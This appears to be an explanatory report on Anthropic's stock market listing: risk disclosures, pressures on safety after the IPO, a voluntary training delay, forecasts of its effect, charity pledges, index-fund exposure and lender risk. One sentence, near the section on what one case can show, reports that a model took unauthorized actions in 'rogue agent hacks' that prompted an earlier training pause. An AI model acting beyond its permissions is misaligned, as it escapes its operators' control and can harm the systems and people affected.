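Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained instead that Anthropic wrote at length about risks to investors but said little about risks to everyone else. He argued that AI companies should have to publish a second prospectus about risks to the public.

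The main defense is that a prospectus is meant to inform potential shareholders. Securities law requires companies to disclose the risks that make an investment speculative, which is why Anthropic described a possible catastrophe partly in terms of regulation and reputation. It also publishes separate risk reports and a detailed "system card" for each major model, which are better places for technical evidence. The prospectus also used the words "existential risks to humanity", even though it was meant to sell shares.

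But length alone doesn't refute Mowshowitz's criticism. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list can be a sign of careful lawyers. A reader can also easily miss one alarming sentence in 69,800 words. His criticism is more convincing as a complaint that Anthropic underemphasized the danger than as a claim that Anthropic left it out.

Anthropic's conduct gives some evidence of how willing it is to accept costs. In October, Amodei said that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies controlled by China (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost, but says that at other times it doesn't.

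He also concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from letting in outside evaluators. The 30 November announcement partly contradicts that conclusion, although the steps Anthropic took alone were much milder than those it wants the law to require of everyone.

### How could listing make Anthropic less careful?

One way is through pay, because Anthropic's staff own a lot of stock and can now see its value change every day. An employee with $2 million of shares loses $100,000 on paper if a delayed launch lowers the price by 5%. She might hesitate to recommend the delay, or her colleagues might resent her for recommending it.

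Staff owned stock before the listing too, and its value already depended on growth. Now the price is public and many of them can soon sell. The lock-up releases more shares on several dates between 15 December and 2 February, so staff may be unusually tempted to protect the price this winter. But a serious accident could hurt the shares far more than a delay, which gives staff a financial reason to prevent accidents. That reason applies only to harms that people would notice and blame on Anthropic while staff still own the stock.

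**Quarterly results** are a second source of pressure. Recent models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so holding one back could soon reduce the revenue it reports. Suppose revenue is growing by 25% a quarter, roughly what Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2027 requires, and a delay pushes all of that growth back by six weeks. Revenue would be about 10% lower than planned, or $13 billion less over the year. This is close to a worst case for a single delayed training run, because existing models would keep selling and staff would keep improving them.

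Private investors also wanted growth, but a disappointing quarter at a private company doesn't make headlines or cut the company's market value by $100 billion in an afternoon.

Shareholder lawsuits are a weaker reason to rush a launch than they may seem. Shareholders cannot win a securities fraud case just by showing that a delay cost them money. They must also show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important. Directors of a public benefit corporation also have extra legal room to put safety ahead of profit. The main legal risk comes from promising a launch date and then hiding a delay, so the law gives Anthropic more reason to disclose delays than to avoid them.

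Amodei wrote on 30 November that Anthropic had "recently decided" to delay its next model, without giving the date of the decision. If Anthropic made the decision before selling shares on 18 November, buyers could ask whether it should have told them. They would struggle to show that they had lost money, since the shares rose when the news came out.

Anthropic's need for new capital is probably the most important pressure in the long run. It has committed to spend far more on computing than it has in cash, and the lower its share price, the more shares it must issue to raise the same amount. Raising $50 billion would take about 447 million shares at the 2 December closing price of $111.78 and about 602 million at $83, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If investors came to dislike safety delays, each delay could lower the share price and make the next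 share sale more expensive.

Anthropic would have needed this money even if it had stayed private, and a few large private investors might have had more influence over it than thousands of public ones. The listing may therefore have made the company less dependent on any single investor but more sensitive to overall market sentiment.

### How could it make Anthropic more careful?

The obvious benefit of the listing is cash. Anthropic now has close to $250 billion, including the proceeds, which is about three and a half times what it must pay for computing over the next year. It can therefore afford a delay that loses it some sales for a few months, without raising more money. But it raised most of that cash to pay for more computing power, which will help it build more capable models and make faster progress after any delay.

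**Audited accounts** have limited value for safety, because auditors check revenue, costs and debts and have no duty to judge whether a model is safe. METR's review of the August risk report was closer to a safety audit, but it resulted from Anthropic's own policy, not from a rule for listed companies. The accounts can still help outsiders see the financial cost of caution. For example, they may show whether revenue growth slowed after Anthropic held back a model.

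**Liability for false statements** probably has a stronger effect, judging by Anthropic's amendments. The company had warned that it might miss an acceleration in its research, then changed the warning to an admission that it had already missed one. US courts can find a warning misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, a federal appeals court let Alphabet's shareholders pursue such a claim over a privacy flaw in its Google+ social network.

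Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had met its research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Without the IPO, the public might have learned this later. But the listing may not be the only reason for the disclosure, because METR had published its review five days earlier and Anthropic had said it planned to publish more on the subject soon.

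People who bought shares in the offering can sue over a seriously misleading prospectus without proving that Anthropic meant to deceive them. Their damages depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. At the low of $75.61 on 24 November, the shares were $7.39 below that price, a loss of $8.3 billion across all the shares in the IPO. At early December prices, buyers who still held their shares would have had no such loss to claim.

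Liability can also make a company more guarded. Executives who know that shareholders' lawyers will read every sentence may prefer vague warnings to specific ones and discourage researchers from discussing their doubts in public. Anthropic blacked out parts of its August report for a different reason, to avoid helping competitors, and that reason still applies after the listing.

Public shareholders cannot vote out Anthropic's leaders for being too cautious, because the co-founders and the trust control the votes. This helps if the leaders want to be careful and investors object. But it doesn't stop the share price from falling, and it would protect the leaders just as well if they decided to take more risks.

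These arguments suggest that investors have little power to force Anthropic to release a model immediately. They are more likely to influence the company gradually, through the value of employees' savings and the cost of raising new capital.

### What did protesters demand on listing day?

More than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors that then build their own. They feared that people would lose control of the process. According to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), police arrested four protesters for blocking the front doors, including Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the campaign group Stop AI.

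KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reported that one of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives". Other protesters were more worried about an AI bubble. Anthropic says on its website that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

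In New York, police arrested at least four more people at the Nasdaq's building in Times Square. That protest had different aims. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) described objections to using pension savings to buy AI stocks and to the military's use of Claude.

Anthropic would find it very hard to accept the complete ban that the San Francisco protesters wanted. It would rule out what Mowshowitz considers the company's core business plan, and Anthropic had told investors that AI was already speeding up its research. But concern about the practice extends well beyond protest groups. A few days before the listing, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

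### What did Anthropic announce on 30 November?

Amodei set out the company's position in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called for new laws and described several steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for them:

| Step | What it means |
|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model moves from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks |
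| Release pause | No general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves the filters that detect misuse |
| Waiting period | Anthropic waits 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models' capabilities |
| Staff moves | Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following |
| Outside evaluators | METR, SecureBio and Accenture have access to the company similar to that of employees |

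Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Some reports, including Johnson's, treated the training delay and the release pause as one. The six-week delay applies only to pretraining, and Amodei gave no end date for the pause in general releases. Smaller-scale research continues throughout.

He said the training delay had two main purposes. Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment. He wrote that no accident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

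Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development. He thinks a halt is impractical and would give up great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He prefers what he calls a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts safer practices and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this approach involves a conflict, because a company has more influence when it is ahead, but staying ahead also speeds up the field.

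He wants to slow down the most dangerous part through laws that would let the government block a model that poses an unacceptable risk. The laws would also bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using much more capable new models to improve later ones. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a much shorter version, which the company calls an experiment.

### Did investors reward the delay?

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened that Monday. By the close, the gain had more than doubled. The rise added about $190 billion to Anthropic's market value, according to *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026). Investors traded 335.5 million shares, 2.3 times as many as on the previous trading day.

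정 suggested that the safety measures had increased trust in the company. That is plausible, because customers may prefer a supplier that takes security seriously, and investors may have seen the delay as a sign that Anthropic believed it was well ahead.

But there was other important news. Reports that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to withstand quantum computers helped push up cybersecurity stocks, with Cloudflare gaining 11.9% and Palo Alto Networks 10.1%. Rumors of a discovery had circulated all weekend, so even the jump at the opening may have had little to do with the delay. Technology stocks also rose generally, and some investors may have thought the shares were cheap after the previous week's fall.

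Announcing a safety delay did not make the share price collapse, and other news and buying more than made up for any disappointment. The price therefore doesn't show that investors like safety delays.

### How much will the steps slow things down?

Very little, according to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that studies how quickly AI might transform its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave these median estimates from the group's model:

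| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid AI progress | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement in a model from January 2027 | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

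The training delay has so little effect in the model because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Staff can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and their December work will still be useful when pretraining begins in January. Lifland thought the estimate was slightly too low, and the group describes its figures for the longer wait as highly uncertain.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, since six weeks may be a serious commercial sacrifice for Anthropic but barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

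The estimate also measures only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its model, or to fix a fault in how it trains models, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Anthropic has not yet published the evidence about its security and alignment work that would be needed to judge this.

Lifland welcomed the announcement but thought it did not go nearly far enough. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe could take many years, so the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. He also prefers limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. Amodei is more enthusiastic about holding back models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. But someone must judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and Lifland doubts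 that the science of risk assessment is good enough to make those judgments uncontroversial.

Mowshowitz (2026) questioned Anthropic's whole strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence in order to run its "race to the top", and so encourages its competitors to do both. He doubts that this tradeoff is worthwhile because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

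Some readers were more impressed. Commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving its models to making them safe. If those moves last, they could matter more than the six-week pause, because they would change what the company works on after January.

### What can one case show?

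Anthropic announced that it was voluntarily delaying a model within two weeks of its stock market debut, when many staff were waiting to sell shares and the price had only just recovered from falling below $83. Being listed therefore doesn't always prevent the company from choosing to delay a model.

The November delay does not show that listing made Anthropic more careful. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had paused some training for several weeks in the summer, before it had public shareholders. That pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. By Amodei's account, the November delay was proactive, which could be a sign of greater caution. But Anthropic had just decided that it had met its research threshold, which called for more work on security and alignment. It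 was also facing strong criticism from safety researchers and a new Congress likely to regulate AI. It might have made the same decision as a private company.

Outsiders also see only some of Anthropic's choices. The company has good reason to publicize a delay, but if it shortened a test to meet a launch date, the public might never find out. The outside evaluators may help if they can publish what they see.

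The pause in general releases may be a better test than the training delay, because holding back a finished model loses sales immediately. A model that starts pretraining in January would not have earned anything for months anyway. If competitors release better models during the pause and Anthropic's growth slows, its leaders will have to decide, while investors are losing money, whether the misuse filters are good enough.

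## Who else gains or loses with the share price?

Amazon and Google stand to gain or lose the most from Anthropic's share price. Their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the $83 offer price and about $449 billion at the closing price of $121.04 on 3 December. The price also determines how much charities will receive from the co-founders and staff. From 21 December it will affect people who save through funds that track the Nasdaq-100 index, though probably by no more than $60 to $150 of every $10,000 they hold. The danger to the wider financial system is harder to judge, because there is no full public record of who lends to Anthropic's suppliers.

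### Earlier investors and staff

The December price comes from *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (MarketWatch, 2026). The share counts for Amazon and Google come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the co-founders' count follows from figures in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

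| Holder | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | $161 billion | $235 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | $147 billion | $214 billion |
| The seven co-founders | About 1.67 billion | $139 billion | $202 billion |

Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, and Google about $33 billion, including its $10 billion in the private placement. At the December price, the two had a combined paper gain of nearly $400 billion.

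Amazon's position is larger than the table shows because it still holds notes that can convert into about 1.55 billion more shares, worth about $187 billion at the December price. Amazon lent the money in 2023 and 2024, and the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

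Employees' total holdings are harder to work out. Staff, former staff and some others could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, and NPR reported that employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings. If that limit applied to the whole group, the group held about 3.15 billion shares and options, worth very roughly $260 billion at $83 a share and $380 billion at $121.04, before subtracting the cost of exercising the options.

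More than 400 venture investors also own stock. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Menlo Ventures each own less than 2% of the company, worth less than about $32 billion at the December price. Lightspeed led a funding round in March 2025, when Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion. Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025, and Bloomberg valued its stake at more than $26 billion.

Sound Ventures, a firm that the actor Ashton Kutcher co-founded and left months before the IPO, made a much higher return. Fortune reported that it had turned $435 million into a stake worth about $7 billion, 16 times as much. If Fortune used the offer price, Sound owned about 84 million shares and paid a little over $5 each. The stake would have been worth $6.2 billion at the lowest price so far, $73.85, and $10.2 billion on 3 December.

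Most of that money would go to Sound's clients, because venture firms mainly invest for others, such as pension funds and universities. If Sound's managers keep 20% of the profit, a common arrangement, selling the stake for $7 billion would bring them about $1.3 billion and their clients $5.7 billion. Even at the lowest share price, Sound's stake was worth 14 times what it had invested, so an early investor like this can be almost indifferent to a week's fall that leaves everyone who bought in the IPO with a loss.

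### How the stakes affect Amazon's and Google's profits

While Anthropic was private, its shares had no daily market price. US accounting rules generally let a company that owns such shares keep them on its books at an old value until a new transaction, such as a funding round, shows that their value has changed. The company then records the whole change at once as a gain or loss in net income.

These gains were already large before the IPO. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon's private investments, chiefly Anthropic, gained $62.9 billion between January and September, and Google's parent, Alphabet, has reported an unrealized gain of $117 billion on its stake.

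Amazon and Google now have a market price for valuing their Anthropic stakes at the end of every quarter. The value of their unlisted Class N stock should follow the traded price closely, since Class N shares usually convert to Class A when sold. Each $1 change in the share price over a quarter should move Amazon's pre-tax profit by about $1.9 billion and Google's by about $1.8 billion.

If Anthropic's shares end December at $121.04 instead of $83, for example, Amazon's pre-tax profit for the year will be about $74 billion higher. That is more than six years of the minimum payments Anthropic owes Amazon for computing, which average $11 billion a year. Unlike those payments, the gain brings Amazon no cash until it sells the shares. Operating profit, which leaves out gains on investments, is a better guide to how Amazon's own business is doing.

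Because Amazon's remaining notes are still debt, changes in their value go into a separate part of shareholders' equity and reach its net income only when the notes convert or Amazon sells them. Anthropic records a loss on the notes as soon as they rise in value. So the same rise in the share price can appear as a loss at Anthropic this quarter and as a profit at Amazon a year or more later.

### Promises to charity

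Charities stand to receive stock or money from four sources:

- The seven co-founders have each promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock.
- Anthropic has committed about 847 million shares to its new Public Benefit Fund.
- Employees have pledged some of their own stock.
- Anthropic matches employees' donations, by as much as three to one.

The co-founders' promise is the largest and the least binding. Anthropic says in its filing that the pledges are voluntary and not legally enforceable, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Canelakes (2026) stressed in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that a co-founder could withdraw a pledge.

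Anthropic already records its program for matching employees' donations as an expense, including $2.0 billion in the third quarter. In its job advertisements, the company once offered to match donations three to one on up to half of an employee's stock grant, but it later offered one to one on up to a quarter. Under the older terms, an employee with 10,000 shares could give 5,000, and Anthropic would add 15,000. The charity would get 20,000 shares, worth $1.66 million at $83 a share or $2.42 million at $121.04.

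Those 15,000 shares leave other shareholders owning a slightly smaller part of the company, an effect that The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* highlighted before the IPO. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) cites TechCrunch's estimates of $53 billion for the matches and $23 billion for employees' own pledges. At a share price of about $95, which the same article used to value the Public Benefit Fund, the matches would take about 560 million shares, or 4% of those now in issue.

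The total depends heavily on the price. This table assumes that TechCrunch used $95 throughout:

| Source | At $73.85 | At $83 | At $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledges | $100 billion | $112 billion | $163 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $63 billion | $70 billion | $102 billion |
| Company matches | $41 billion | $46 billion | $68 billion |
| Employees' pledges | $18 billion | $20 billion | $29 billion |
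| Total, rounded | $220 billion | $250 billion | $360 billion |

Charities may wait years for much of the money. Faisal wrote on 21 November that none of the money in TechCrunch's estimate had yet been given. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Once an employee transfers shares to a charity, US tax law treats the gift as final. Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds, which are accounts run by a charity in which the donor recommends where the money goes and when. The donor can take the tax deduction immediately and leave the money in the fund for a long time.

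Nobody has published a breakdown of the money by charitable cause. Pollard mentions hopes for global health and animal welfare, and the philosopher Peter Singer called the money a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. These three causes and AI safety are among the main causes of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give. Some of Anthropic's founders and early staff have ties to the movement.

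### Could the money compromise AI safety groups?

Some AI safety groups test Anthropic's models, criticize its policies or lobby for laws that would slow it down. If they rely on donors who hold Anthropic stock, their income could fall if their work succeeds and lowers the share price.

Suppose a donor gives a testing group the same number of Anthropic shares every year, a gift worth $10 million at a share price of $121.04. At $83 it would be worth $6.9 million, and the group might have to lay off staff. If the group found a serious fault in a new Claude model, publishing the finding could help cause that fall in the share price.

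One report will rarely move the price of a company this size, so self-censorship is a more realistic danger. Researchers may soften criticism of Anthropic because their main donors work there. Donors can also distort the field without pressuring anyone, by giving more to groups whose views they share. A group that wants to halt frontier AI development might find few supporters among people whose savings depend on that development.

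The conflict existed before the IPO. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is also a major donor to AI safety groups. The listing makes the sums much larger, but it also makes the conflict easier to reduce, because donors and charities can sell their shares on the open market once any lock-up ends.

A charity that sells its shares on the day it receives them no longer loses money when the price falls. Donors could also promise several years of cash in advance, which would let a group criticize Anthropic without worrying about next year's budget. Groups that formally evaluate Anthropic could refuse its employees' money, though not all could replace it.

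There is also a good case for accepting the money. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, and some may want to fund the company's toughest critics. The field already depends on the opinions of a few large donors, so thousands of new donors could make it more independent, provided they don't all give through the same few advisers.

### Savers who never chose the shares

Index funds must buy every company in the index they track, so anyone who saves through such a fund, perhaps in a workplace pension, will own some Anthropic shares soon after the company joins that index.

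MSCI, whose indexes guide many international funds, added Anthropic to its global standard indexes as of the close on 30 November, the day the shares rose 16%. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 before trading opens on 21 December. That index covers 100 of the largest non-financial companies on Nasdaq's exchange.

New companies used to wait months to join such indexes. Some index providers relaxed their rules before SpaceX's IPO in June, and a large enough company can now enter the Nasdaq-100 after 15 trading days, according to MarketWatch. Anthropic will reach that mark on 10 December. Its entry coincides with the index's yearly reshuffle, and Nasdaq will announce the other changes on 11 December.

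The S&P 500 may take much longer to add Anthropic. It has traditionally required about a year of trading and a net profit over the latest four quarters, and Anthropic has just reported a nine-month loss of $104 billion.

Estimates of how much Nasdaq-100 funds will buy vary widely. More than $800 billion tracks the index, so each estimate implies a rough share of a typical holding:

| Source of the estimate | Expected buying | Anthropic's part of a $10,000 holding |
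|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence | $4.6 billion | About $58 |
| Estimates cited by Investing.com | $6 billion | About $75 |
| JPMorgan | More than $12 billion | At least $150 |

The three figures come, in order, from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100*; Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026); and Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On the middle estimate, a saver with $10,000 in the index would lose about $38 if Anthropic's share price halved.

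The same saver is also exposed to Anthropic indirectly, through funds that hold Amazon. Liverance (2026) calculated in *Amazon's $18 Billion Anthropic Bet Is Worth $159 Billion* that Amazon's stake in Anthropic, at the offer price, equalled 5.5% of Amazon's market value. So for every $500 a fund holds in Amazon, about $28 depends on Anthropic. This applies to S&P 500 funds too, even though Anthropic is not in that index. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, shares in Nvidia and other AI companies would probably fall too, which could cost index savers far more than the fall in Anthropic's own shares.

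The effect on Anthropic's share price could be larger than the effect on savers. According to Dina, Intropic estimates that index funds together would buy up to 30% of the shares offered. That is about 338 million shares, including the over-allotment, worth $41 billion at the December price. Nasdaq-100 funds would buy only about 50 million of them on the $6 billion estimate, so funds that follow MSCI's and other broad indexes would have to do most of the buying.

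Parekh, a newsletter writer, compared index funds to geese being force-fed. He objects that the funds must buy a new company's shares regardless of price, before the company has had a year or so to prove itself. Other traders know in advance when the funds will buy, so they can buy first and sell to the funds at a higher price.

That objection is sound, but the cost to each saver is small. If the funds spend $6 billion on shares that the rush has made 10% too expensive, they overpay by about $550 million in total, or $7 for every $10,000 invested. Savers would also miss a year of gains if the funds waited and the company did well. The stronger complaint is that the money goes to early investors and staff, who can sell more shares from 15 December, just as funds that have to buy enter the market.

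### What did Senator Warren ask?

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has pressed this complaint for months. In June she asked the SEC to delay SpaceX's IPO, partly because of the new index rules and their effect on retirees, according to the committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026).

Warren wrote to Dario Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic's public filing. Stan reported her warning that the IPO could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, and Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026) took its headline from her language. According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, her main questions included whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, how raising money from the public would affect the risks, and which spending commitments it could not cancel.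 She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company.

Warren set a deadline of 3 November for a reply. Anthropic does not appear to have published one, but in its amendment of 2 November it gave the total for its commitments and identified which parts were conditional. It did not separate out revenue from unconnected customers. Warren issued another statement on 18 November, and the sale went ahead that evening.

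Her question about connected customers is about what critics call circular deals. Google invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Google for computing, and Google reports both more revenue and a gain on its Anthropic shares. Matt Scherer, who co-wrote a report on preparing for the end of an AI bubble, argued in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) that these deals make the industry's finances hard to understand and that workers and retirees would suffer when the bills came due.

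Circular payments boost the reported revenue of Anthropic's suppliers more than Anthropic's own. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months came through the cloud companies' marketplaces, but that money ultimately came from the businesses using Claude. The circular payments are Anthropic's computing bills, which Google and Amazon count as revenue.

Blocking the IPO, as Scherer wanted, would have kept some retirement savings out of the shares. It would not have canceled any of the contracts, and outsiders would have known less about them. His own figure of nearly $900 billion in commitments came from documents that Anthropic had to publish to list.

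### From the share price to the lenders

Warren's larger worry is a chain of losses. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, so it might cut its spending on computing. Suppliers that had borrowed to build data centers would then earn less and might fail to repay their lenders. The evidence gets thinner at each step:

| Step | Public evidence | What is missing |
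|---|---|---|
| New capital becomes more expensive | To raise $50 billion, Anthropic would have to issue 413 million shares at $121.04 but 602 million at $83 | When it will next need to sell shares |
| Anthropic spends less on computing | It can leave the SpaceX contracts on 90 days' notice from early 2027 and defer up to $42 billion of rent to Broadcom | Any sign that a lower share price would lead it to do so |
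| Suppliers lose income | SpaceX received $5.03 billion in one quarter from a customer that is probably Anthropic | How much most other suppliers depend on Anthropic |
| Lenders lose money | SpaceX had to offer 8.3% interest on $32 billion of debt in November | Which banks, insurers and funds hold suppliers' debts, and how much |

The second step is unlikely in the near future, because Anthropic has enough cash to keep paying its suppliers through a long slump in its share price.

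A fall in demand for Claude would be much more dangerous. It would reduce both the share price and Anthropic's ability to pay, and competitors that rent from the same suppliers might be in similar trouble. November's fall looked different. The shares dropped below $83 and recovered within days, with no reported change to any supply contract.

The most important gap in the evidence is about lenders. Shareholders' losses usually hurt only the shareholders, but a bank that loses enough can cut its lending to everyone else. In January, Warren and her colleagues asked the Treasury to investigate the AI industry's debts, but the Treasury did not confirm that it would. A bill announced in June would require the Treasury to collect data on those debts from financial firms, according to Senate Banking Committee (2026). The bill should have a better chance in the Senate once Democrats take control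 next January, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What changed for OpenAI?

After Anthropic's debut, OpenAI still planned to go public in 2027, Stan reported, so the listing does not seem to have changed its timetable. But it has changed the price OpenAI can expect, because investors can now compare OpenAI with a publicly traded competitor. That comparison is reportedly one reason OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's fully diluted valuation has since risen to about $2.2 trillion. If it stays there, OpenAI can argue that its target is too low.

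Fund managers who have studied Anthropic's computing costs, customer retention and spending commitments will also expect the same figures from OpenAI. OpenAI will find it harder to explain away weak figures as normal for the industry, because investors can compare them with Anthropic's.

The new index rules would help OpenAI. If it lists on the Nasdaq and is large enough, index funds might have to start buying its shares within about a month, and banks can mention that demand when they sell them.

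But OpenAI will probably not benefit from scarcity as Anthropic did. When Altman spoke of unmet demand for AI shares in November, Anthropic was putting only 1.1 billion shares on the market. After Anthropic's annual results, about 4.45 billion could be free to trade, worth nearly $540 billion at the December price. Investors who want shares in a leading AI developer will then have plenty to buy before OpenAI sells any.
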